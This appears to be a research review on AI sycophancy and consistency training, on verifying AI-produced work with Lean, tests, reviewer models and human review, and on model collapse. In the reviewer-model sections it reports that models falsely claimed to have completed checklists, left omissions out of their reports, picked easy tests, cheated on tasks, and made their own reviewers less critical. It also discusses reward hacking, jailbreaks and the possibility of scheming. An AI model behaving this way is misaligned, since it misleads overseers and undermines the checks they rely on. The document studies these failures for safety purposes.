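In *Anti-slop interventions*, Demski described the models he wanted by four properties:

- The model's values apply in every context. If it avoids false claims when it answers quiz questions, it also avoids them when it reports on its own work.
- Its beliefs propagate. When it learns that a lemma is false, it also gives up the results that depended on the lemma.
- It prefers reasons to rationalisations, so it does not pick a conclusion first and then look for arguments to support it.
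- It knows its limits and can tell when a question is too hard for it.

When Greenblatt used Opus 4.5, it lacked the first property, because its reports didn't mention omissions that it disclosed when he asked about them. The circular proofs that Demski received look like rationalisation, since the model started with the conclusion and then produced steps to reach it. Rewards for calibration address the last property.

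Becoming more capable may not make a model more coherent. A large company can do far more than it could with ten employees, but its departments may still work against each other.

### Logical induction

Demski suggests drawing ideas from logical induction, a mathematical theory of belief. In a comment collected in *All of abramdemski's Comments + Replies*, he said the paper on it was probably the best thing to read, and that the idea is to think of probabilities as prices in a prediction market.

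*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from a gap in probability theory, which gives no rules for a reasoner that has not yet worked out everything its beliefs imply. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, but nobody can be that sure before computing the digit.

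In logical induction, the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each mathematical statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true. Every day a source of proofs publishes more theorems, the reasoner revises its prices, and traders buy or sell at those prices. The traders are efficiently computable programs, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the reasoner if it can make unlimited gains while risking only limited losses. If no such trader can exploit the reasoner, the reasoner is a logical inductor.

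Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked about $50. From then on, the trader makes 50 cents a day without risk, so a logical inductor has to raise the price. Traders can also profit from inconsistent prices. If someone proves that at least one of A and B is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can pay 50 cents for a pair worth at least $1. This works even if nobody finds out which statement is true.

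Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. It combines a growing collection of traders into one and sets each day's prices so that this combined trader can gain almost nothing. Over time, a logical inductor's prices converge to a consistent set of probabilities, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. A logical inductor also learns patterns before it has proofs. If the digits of π are hard to predict, its probability that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10 per cent for large n.

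On any particular day, though, the prices can be badly wrong. The guarantees hold only in the limit or after a time that may be extremely long, and they allow traders to make large gains as long as those gains are bounded. The algorithm, which Garrabrant and colleagues call "ultimately impractical", also wastes computing power and does not select which questions to work on.

Because of these drawbacks, the theory can't be applied directly to a language model. A language model produces text rather than a list of statements with prices, and the probability it states can change with the wording of the question. The theory also needs a steady supply of proofs to decide which shares pay out, and nothing comparable exists for claims about research strategy. Only that supply ties the reasoner's beliefs to the truth. If the proofs started from false but consistent axioms, a logical inductor would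 come to believe the consequences of those axioms. But researchers can still borrow the theory's test by looking for bets that a model would lose whatever happens if it bet according to its stated beliefs.

### Betting against a forecaster

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied this test to predictions, whose outcomes may not be known for years. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60 per cent chance of happening and a 60 per cent chance of not happening, and will trade at those prices. A trader sells the forecaster one share in each outcome for $1.20 in total. Exactly one share pays out $1, so the trader keeps 20 cents whatever happens.

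At fixed prices the trader could repeat this forever. Paleka and colleagues therefore measured the profit against a simulated market maker whose prices move as people trade. If the forecaster gives the event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit in dollars is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The profit is zero when p and q add up to 1. When both are 0.6, it is about 4 cents. The trader does best by pushing both prices down to 0.5, which loses ln(0.6/0.5), or 18 cents, on the outcome that happens and gains ln(0.5/0.4), or 22 cents, on the other. Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of at least 1 cent as a failure. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of roughly that size.

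They tested models from 2024 on ten rules of this kind, mostly with 500 sets of related questions for each rule. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on an event and its opposite 58 per cent of the time, and the check on paraphrased questions 56 per cent of the time. Newer models may do much better.

More consistent forecasters were usually more accurate, but some consistency rules predicted accuracy much better than others. The best predictor was the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) should equal P(A and B). Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on the website questions and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that contradicted themselves more were, if anything, more accurate. The study compared only a small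 number of forecasters, and better models may be both more consistent and more accurate without one causing the other.

Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the prices the best trader would have moved them to. The new forecasts were more consistent with the rules used to correct them, but they were not reliably more consistent with other rules or more accurate about actual events. A useless forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every question passes seven of the ten checks.

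### Training models to ignore irrelevant cues

Developers can also train for consistency directly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They paired each plain question with a version that added a misleading cue, such as a remark that the user liked a wrong answer. They used two training methods, neither of which requires knowing the correct answer. In one, the model answered the plain question and learned to give the same answer to the version with the cue. The other trained the model to have more similar internal activations on the two versions.

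They used the same methods against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role play. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from separate training runs for sycophancy and jailbreaks, were:

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Before training | Matching answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not adopt the user's wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Correct on plain questions | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
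| Complied with disguised harmful requests | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Answered harmless requests that looked harmful | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Gemini had little sycophancy to remove. On Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model, matching answers raised the share of wrong suggestions the model resisted from 67.8 to 79.5 per cent, and accuracy on plain questions rose slightly. The effect on jailbreaks was much larger, but Gemini then refused more than a quarter of the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding suitable training examples would fix this, but they did not try it. According to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), researchers have also used consistency training against persona drift, in which a model departs from its intended character.

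Consistency training could reduce the sycophancy that worried Wentworth by teaching a model to assess a plan the same way whether or not its users reveal that they like it. But the model should still change its assessment when a colleague raises a sound objection. Irpan and colleagues warn that models might learn to ignore too much. The title of a later paper, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), states a similar concern as a finding.

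### Training that makes a fault worse

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave in four ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training, in 602 runs altogether. Matching activations reduced reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average, and matching answers reduced it by 49. But the same two methods increased sycophancy by 19 and 10 points. The sycophancy test measured whether the model agreed with a user's false claims, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6).

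These models often gave sycophantic answers even to the plain prompts, so the training copied the fault. Irpan's team had started with models that mostly behaved well on plain prompts, and for jailbreaks had kept only requests that the model refused when they were undisguised. Such a filter works only if someone can recognise good behaviour, and consistency training was supposed to avoid that difficulty.

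Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens erratic faults and strengthens stable ones. Their models' reward hacking took many forms, whereas their sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise. But consistency doesn't explain the whole effect, because training models on their own first answers also reduced reward hacking, by 7 points on average, and left sycophancy almost unchanged.

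The danger may be smaller for ordinary chat models. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training increased sycophancy by about 20 points in versions that had only been pretrained, but hardly changed it in versions that had also gone through RLHF. Model size may matter too. Consistency training tended to increase reward hacking in models with 70 billion parameters, but Africa and Mani ran each of these settings only once, so it is unclear whether the faults of larger models are more stable.

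### Labels that predict one another

Unsupervised elicitation tries to draw out what a model has learned without giving it correct answers. Internal coherence maximisation, a method proposed by Jiaxin Wen and other researchers in 2025, does this by looking for a set of labels, such as "true" or "false" for a list of claims, in which the model can predict each label from the others. The hope is that pretraining has taught the model to distinguish truth from falsehood, so that correct labels fit together better than incorrect ones. The labels also have to be logically consistent, because otherwise the method could label every claim "true" and make each label perfectly predictable. For example, two claims that contradict each other must get different labels.

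In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report that methods of this kind can match training on correct labels. They prove that internal coherence maximisation and debate are both special cases of a search for the behaviour that is most compressible and jointly predictable across contexts. A behaviour is compressible if a short rule describes it.

Truth may often be the simplest rule that fits a model's answers, but "what most people would say" can be just as simple. The two rules give the same labels for most school mathematics and different ones for popular misconceptions. On a question about aligning a superintelligence, the most coherent labels might reflect the most common opinion in the training text.

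### Consistent and wrong

Consistency shows only that a set of beliefs could all be true together. If every step of a plan relies on the same false assumption, the steps will not contradict one another. Omissions don't cause contradictions either, so the slides that lacked exam material would pass a consistency check. A circular proof would also pass, because its hidden assumption is consistent with its conclusion.

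To find such faults, a user has to get the model to address the same point in two ways. For example, the user can ask the model to check its proof as though someone else had written it, or can compare the model's report with its answers to direct questions about each instruction. If the two answers conflict, the user knows where to look for the mistake but not which answer is wrong.

Training away the conflict is riskier than detecting it, because Opus 4.5 would become more consistent either by mentioning its omissions in its reports or by no longer admitting them when asked. A developer therefore has to choose which answer to train the model toward. The answer to the direct question seems better here, but the developer knows this only from having checked the work.

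Consistency checks probably help safety more than capabilities if developers use them only for evaluation. They work on questions that nobody can grade yet. For example, Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on forecasts for events up to 2028.

Consistency training has so far added little to capabilities, since accuracy on plain questions barely changed. Its safety benefits depend on how the model behaves beforehand. Africa and Mani did not test scheming, but they expect it to be internally consistent, in which case consistency training could strengthen it. Demski's broader goal is a model that applies everything it knows wherever it is relevant. Achieving this would improve capabilities far more, so critics object to pursuing it openly.

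## Checking outputs before anyone relies on them

A plan can be internally consistent and still be wrong, so someone has to check it against something outside the plan before using it. Checks range from formal proof, which almost never accepts a bad argument, to a quick read by a busy colleague. How much to trust work that passes depends on how often the check accepts bad work and how much of the work was bad to begin with.

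### What a pass is worth

Suppose AI systems write 1,000 research proposals, of which 50 are sound. A check passes 95 per cent of the sound proposals and 10 per cent of the flawed ones, so it gives the right verdict about nine times out of ten. But because flawed proposals are so common, the check passes an average of 95 flawed proposals and 47.5 sound ones, so only a third of the proposals that pass are sound.

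The calculation is simpler in odds. The odds that a proposal is sound start at 1 to 19. A pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, which makes them 1 to 2. A second check with the same pass rates multiplies them by 9.5 again if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, but leaves them unchanged if it makes exactly the same mistakes.

| Checks | Sound proposals left | Flawed proposals left | Share sound |
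|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One | 47.5 | 95 | 33% |
| Two with the same blind spots | 47.5 | 95 | 33% |
| Two, where the second catches half of the flaws that the first missed | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| Two with independent mistakes | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |

Two independent checks leave an expert with about 55 proposals to read instead of 1,000, but they also reject five good ones. Better authors also help. If 15 per cent of the proposals were sound instead of 5 per cent, 63 per cent of those that passed a single check would be sound.

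### Formal proof

Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, comes closest to catching every flawed argument. A user states a theorem in Lean's language and writes a proof. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results, however convincing the proof sounds. Authors can leave a gap by writing the word "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning, so readers look for that word first. Quartz (2026) reported that it did not appear in the Lean files for the solutions to ten old problems that OpenAI released in August 2026. A careful reader also checks that the author has not added convenient axioms.

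After that, nobody needs to read the proof to know that it is valid, but somebody still has to read the theorem, because Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is provable, since there are no even primes greater than 2. A research-level theorem may depend on dozens of definitions, and if two of its assumptions subtly contradict each other, anything follows from them. Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a formula copied from a textbook. For instance, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

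Mathematicians can guard against this by proving that at least one object satisfies the assumptions, or by asking someone who has not seen the original theorem to translate the formal version back into English. Both checks require human attention. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company's staff helped to formalise the ten proofs, and they take responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

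OpenAI's next release, on 6 October 2026, was much larger. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit had found the problems, and that a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results had been released without full verification. The 17 manuscripts withdrawn or revised on the first day make up about 2 per cent of the release, but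 the error rate among the results without Lean proofs will stay unknown until specialists have read them, which can take months for a single major result.

Formalising a proof can take less time than finding it. OpenAI said that its model spent about 88 hours on its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours on formalisation and verification, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. If that ratio is typical, a laboratory would have time to formalise most of its results before publishing them. A Lean proof still wouldn't show that a result is new or important, or help mathematicians to understand it.

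The hard part of formally verifying an alignment plan is stating what to prove. A formal guarantee would need a mathematical description of the AI system, its surroundings and what counts as harm. Lean could then check a proof that the plan works in the system described. People would still have to judge whether the description fits the real system, and a mistake there could be as fatal as a mistake in the proof.

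### Tests and citations

Software tests are weaker than proofs but take almost no effort to repeat. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations, spend no time on a proposed change until it has passed about 200 automated jobs, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* by project lead Daniel Stenberg. They then review the code themselves. They have good reason to, since maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests.

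Tests are weaker evidence that code works when whoever wrote the code also wrote the tests. In the Redwood Research post on Claude Opus, Greenblatt reports that the models tended to choose narrow tests that were almost sure to pass, and strongly tended to avoid running a whole program from start to finish. He guesses that failed tests had led to low rewards in training. A user can avoid this problem by writing a few tests of the whole program before the model starts, and keeping them where the model can't change them.

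A source is the nearest equivalent of a test for a factual claim. A system with retrieval searches a collection of documents, copies relevant passages into the model's context window and prompts the model to cite them in its answer. The reader can then check the answer against the cited passages, but it may still be wrong. In the TruthRL experiments, the model often answered incorrectly even when it had retrieved documents to read.

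A citation check has three stages, each harder than the one before. A program can look up whether the cited source exists, and then search it for the quoted words. A person or a model then has to read the passage and judge whether it supports the claim. A claim can fail at this stage even if the quotation is accurate, for instance if the source reports a result in mice and the answer applies it to people. No stage shows whether the model left out a better source that contradicts the claim.

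The first stage is still worthwhile because many fabrications are crude. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) examines one of the false security reports that curl used to receive. The function named in the report did not exist, the crash did not happen, and its author had made up the record of a debugging session. Searching the code for the function's name would have shown within seconds that it was missing.

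### Reviewer models

When no proof, test or source can settle whether work is correct, a second AI can look for faults in it. Greenblatt tried this at length with Opus 4.5. He gave the model a checklist to complete before it could finish, which included starting a reviewer. His software let the model stop only by printing a statement that it had completed the checklist, but the model sometimes printed the statement when it was false. He got better results by adding a separate planning agent, which split the work into smaller tasks, checked each result and reassigned any missing work, often to a new agent with an empty context window.

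Greenblatt estimates that such measures, tailored to his own problems, resolved about 80 per cent of one aspect of the fault and about 50 per cent of a related one. He thinks a general-purpose version would have done worse. The measures also made the work slower and more bloated. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the model spent too long going through it.

The reviewers' main weakness was accepting what they read. A polished write-up sometimes led them to conclude that a project had succeeded when it had not, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Some runs that cheated got better reviews than runs that had achieved more. When a working agent started its own reviewer, it sometimes gave instructions that made the review much less critical. In the terms of the worked example, a reviewer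 that relies on the author's account misses the same problems the author missed.

Reviewers did better when they knew what to look for. Greenblatt had several agents attack the same problem and asked another model to merge their approaches. One approach scored much better than the rest because it blatantly cheated. The merging model did not point this out, and he wasted time improving the combination. When he asked about cheating, the model confirmed it immediately. He recommends telling reviewers which kinds of cheating to look for and telling them not to trust existing descriptions of the work. Naming faults in advance only helps with those the user can anticipate.

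Smyth and colleagues planted defects, which allows a more controlled estimate. Agents that had opened every file still missed 32 per cent of the defects. Two such reviewers would together miss about 10 per cent if their misses were independent, but models tend to overlook the same things, so the real figure is probably higher.

False alarms are the opposite problem, and curl has good data on them. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source software for security faults, sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

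| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| A real vulnerability | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The reviewer had found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, which is impressive for such heavily examined code. But it was bad at judging which problems mattered, though the maintainers had also recently become stricter about what they call a vulnerability. The one report that was completely wrong suggested a fix that would have created the weakness it warned about. Stenberg also found the reports far too long. Two weeks after they arrived, eleven of the problems were still not fixed.

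### Human review

People remain the last check on most AI output, and AI increases the amount they have to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technical chief had set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a program) per engineer. By April 2026 the average developer was writing 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and about 90 per cent of them carried a label crediting AI.

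The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company filled the gap mostly with AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| At least one AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

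Human reviewers still approved about half of the pull requests without commenting, and they may have done anything from reading the changes carefully to approving them unread.

The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were not unusually likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But these measures count only the faults that somebody noticed within the period, and He and colleagues say the measures miss defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They can't show whether the AI reviewers caught as much as people used to. From July 2025 to April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The later figure works out to roughly $19 per pull request, which is still little compared with what an hour of an engineer's time costs.

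Review may also be weakening where safety depends on it more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without visible AI involvement. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with visible AI involvement, though this gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the most heavily automated group, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. In open-source projects more generally, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI help were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little stake in the code got such changes approved faster, and with less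 scrutiny, than core members did.

When people insist on doing part of the work themselves, that part limits how much AI can add. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. The newest tools, which work autonomously, brought the total increase in coding activity to 180 per cent. But MIT Sloan reports that developers using AI started only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. More apps appeared in app stores, while total app use did not grow.

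Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that a lot more of one makes up for very little of the other. A standard production function with this elasticity, and with equal weights chosen here for illustration, is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where Y is output, A is AI effort and H is human effort. If A rises by 180 per cent and H stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 per cent. Review is one of the human tasks in the chain, along with deciding what to build and getting it ready for users, and the study does not separate their effects. If review is a large part of the bottleneck, a tool that makes work easier to check could add more to output than one that writes it faster.

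### What happened at curl

The curl project shows how bad submissions, and later good ones, affected its reviewers. From 2019 it paid people who found vulnerabilities, and for years more than 15 per cent of the reports described real ones. In 2025, as large numbers of AI-written reports arrived, the share fell below 5 per cent. Stenberg wrote that each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours each. Even at the low end, the team spent about 30 hours of work per real vulnerability. Long, well-written fakes did the most damage, while the crudest took only minutes to dismiss.

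Several remedies failed. According to LWN, asking reporters on a form to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, until people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts. Public ridicule helped a little. Stenberg rejected an entrance fee because international payments would have created more work and kept out some honest reporters. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports, hoping to remove the incentive to make them up.

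By April the slop had almost disappeared, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos*, and the share of real vulnerabilities was back at 15 or 16 per cent. Ending the payments may have helped, but Stenberg gives most of the credit to better AI tools because many other projects saw the same change at about the same time, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Reports now often include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault, so a maintainer can test the central claim by running it.

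Yet the workload grew. Stenberg (2026) noted in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* that reports arrived at about twice the rate of 2025, and at about ten a day in one stretch of October. They described real faults, often ones that arise only with combinations of options that nobody uses. An accurate report takes longer to handle than a false one because someone has to assess the fault's severity and fix it.

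The project's latest remedies therefore try to limit the demands on human attention. Since 26 October, reporters have had to post less serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help to assess them. Stenberg (2026) concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. The project also allows each contributor only two open pull requests at once, whether or not they use AI. It is too early to say how well either rule works.

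### When authors can try again

The pass rates in the worked example hold only if nobody is trying to get past the check. Suppose an AI can revise and resubmit a rejected proposal, up to a total of five attempts, and each attempt at a flawed proposal has a 10 per cent chance of passing. Then 41 per cent of the flawed proposals eventually pass. Nearly all the sound ones pass too, but they make up only 11 per cent of the proposals that pass, compared with 33 per cent when each proposal had one attempt. Revision is useful when it removes the flaws, but if it only changes the wording, the check gradually selects for wording that passes.

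Greenblatt saw signs of this. His reviewers seemed to judge a project less accurately when the system doing the work had run its own reviews during the project, even though the final review differed somewhat from those. He also had the impression that models cheated more when he ran several attempts and kept the best. Both observations are informal, but they are consistent with the arithmetic.

Lean withstands repeated attempts much better, since it rejects an invalid proof every time. The weak point is again the theorem statement. If it contains a loophole, a system that makes thousands of attempts is likely to find it, because exploiting the loophole is usually easier than proving what the author meant.

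Developers can protect a check by using it only once, at the end, and hiding its results from the system that does the work. They can also have experts examine a random sample of what passed. In the worked example, experts who carefully read 30 of the 143 proposals that passed could estimate the share of sound ones to within about 15 percentage points. That is accurate enough to show that most of the 143 are bad, provided the experts can recognise a sound proposal.

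### Likely effects on safety and capabilities

Checks on code and mathematics will probably add more to capabilities than to safety. They make AI work usable in fields with large commercial demand, and they can also serve as training rewards. The benefit to security is more mixed, because attackers can find faults with the same tools that curl's maintainers use, and they don't have to repair what they find.

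For alignment proposals, the strong checks are mostly unavailable, and Greenblatt expects reviewer models to work much less well on tasks this hard to check. These models can still help by looking for specific faults, such as a skipped experiment or a result that does not match the logs. A small number of experts must check the rest, and their mistakes may also be correlated if they share the same assumptions. A laboratory could follow curl's example and limit how many proposals its AI systems may have under review at once to what the experts can handle. That would slow the laboratory down, and a competitor that accepted silent approvals would move faster.

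## Reducing generic and repetitive text

People use proofs, tests and reviews to find errors, but generic text may contain none. Researchers have traced its sameness to training data, the tastes of human raters and the way models choose words. The remedies can make text more varied and pleasant to read, but most don't make it more accurate, and some could make careless work harder to spot.

### How people and programs recognise it

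In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define slop. They sorted the answers into seven kinds of fault. Two concern usefulness (too little content for the length, and irrelevance), two concern information (factual errors and bias), and three concern style (repetitive structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone). Generic text mostly has faults of usefulness and style.

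Three professional copy-editors then each read 71 news articles, some by people and some by AI, and 41 short AI answers to search queries. They said whether each text was slop, then highlighted its faults. In the articles, 64 to 80 per cent of the passages that one editor highlighted overlapped with another's, depending on the pair. But the editors hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11. Kappa can look too low when one verdict is uncommon, but a measure that corrects for this gave only 0.07 to 0.21. The editors apparently noticed similar problems but differed over how many a text could have before it became slop.

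The faults that predicted the verdict also depended on the kind of text. They were padding, irrelevance, bias, incoherence and poor tone in news articles, and factual errors and bad structure in the short answers.

Automatic measures matched the editors' judgements poorly. The best one used only sentence structure, and would rank a slop text above an acceptable one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Three language models labelled between 3 and 8 per cent of the texts as slop, while the editors labelled about 34 per cent, and the models agreed with the editors no more often than expected by chance. The editors also disagreed among themselves, so no measure or model could have matched them very well.

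When the researchers asked GPT-5 about one fault at a time, it flagged a fault in 80 per cent of the news articles, close to the 82 per cent in which people marked one. This seemed to be an improvement, but GPT-5 mostly highlighted different words from those people marked. Only 81 per cent of the articles it flagged had a fault that people had marked, which is no better than flagging articles at random.

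Repetition is easier to measure because a program can count it. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) divided the frequency of each word or phrase in a model's stories by its frequency in human writing. In 2,000 stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times as often as in human text, and the words "heart", "hammered" and "ribs" appeared together 1,192 times as often. These counts don't require anyone to judge quality, but they can't detect an empty paragraph that has no overused words or phrases.

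### Training on model output

As AI text spreads across the web, developers collect it along with human writing and train new models on it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed that repeating this can cause model collapse, in which models first lose rare cases and eventually produce text unlike the original data.

A normal distribution shows how it happens. Start with a variance of 1, draw 100 numbers, and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. Then draw 100 numbers from the new distribution and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because the sample's mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, this estimate is too small by an average factor of 99/100. The expected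 variance after k rounds is therefore

(1 − 1/100)ᵏ,

which is about 0.37 after 100 rounds. A few runs with a large variance pull this average up. In a typical run, only about 13 per cent of the original variance is left.

Correcting the estimate for its bias doesn't prevent the collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proved that the variance still shrinks to zero, even though the correction keeps its expected value at 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and losses outweigh equal percentage gains. For instance, a 10 per cent loss followed by a 10 per cent gain leaves 99 per cent of the original.

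Words disappear in a similar way, because a word that happens to be missing from one round's text can never return. By a formula in the same paper, a word that appears once in the original text has about a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten rounds. A word that appears ten times has an 82 per cent chance, and one that appears 100 times is almost certain to survive. Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse from sampling alone would be slow with large datasets. But *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that real systems also favour likely words when they generate text, so even a perfect model would produce too much common text.

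The most effective known remedy is to keep the original data in the training set. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). When each model's stories replaced the previous training data, errors increased every round, and by the eighth round one model was writing about "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers added the new stories to the old data instead, errors stayed level or fell. Models trained only on synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly, when their dataset grew at the same rate, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the result.

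They also proved a version of the result for linear models. If new data replace the old, each round adds the same amount of error, so 100 rounds add 100 units. If the data accumulate, the new data are a shrinking share of the total, and round i adds at most about 1/i² units. The total error is then at most about 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … units, a sum that stays below 1.65 however many rounds follow.

Some damage can occur even when the error is limited. In an experiment with images of faces, accumulating data preserved major differences between faces but lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that a model trained on accumulated data can be worse than one trained only on real data, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. Part of the disagreement may be over the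 definition of collapse, since Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only errors that keep growing. The benefit of fresh human data is less disputed, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which adding some in every round prevented collapse.

Developers could also filter out AI text if they could recognise it. ForTIFAI found that a model is more confident about its own text than about unfamiliar text, which a filter could use. Such a filter might also remove plain human prose, which is easy for models to predict too. *SynthSentry* (2026) addresses detecting AI text in unlabelled collections, and notes that earlier studies of collapse gave no procedure for this. Developers can also select the most useful examples, whatever their origin. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* did this for image generators, using entropy, a measure of variety, and got better images.

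A similar problem can arise without training. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that a model's responses collapse when it retrieves documents it wrote itself.

### What raters prefer

The same model usually gives more varied answers before preference training than after it, so contaminated data probably doesn't explain most of the sameness in today's models. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the sameness to human raters, who tend to like familiar text. A reward model trained on their choices learns to favour it too.

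One test of whether familiarity affects ratings used 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. People still tended to rate an answer as more helpful if a model that had only been pretrained assigned it a higher probability. This is good evidence that familiarity affects ratings, but some of the preference may be justified, since a familiar answer can also be clearer.

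In their theory, the reward for an answer is its true usefulness r plus α times the logarithm of its probability before preference training. RLHF also penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, with strength β. The best policy under this reward gives an answer a probability proportional to

P^γ × exp(r/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

and P is the answer's original probability. Suppose three jokes are equally good, and the original model tells them 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. If α is four times β, γ is 5, and the trained model tells them about 92, 7 and 1 per cent of the time. Even a small preference for the familiar can thus decide between equally good answers.

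Verbalized sampling reduces repetition by changing only the prompt. A user who asks for a joke about coffee five times may get the same joke every time. With verbalized sampling, the user asks once for five jokes and the probability of each, and the most typical response to that request is a varied set. Asking only for answers with a probability below, for example, 1 per cent makes them even more varied.

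In *Verbalized Sampling*, people rated the variety of pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, most of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a prompt asking for many answers at once, so the probabilities may matter less than the theory suggests. A model judge also rated answers from the basic version of verbalized sampling somewhat lower in quality, though the drop was smaller for larger models.

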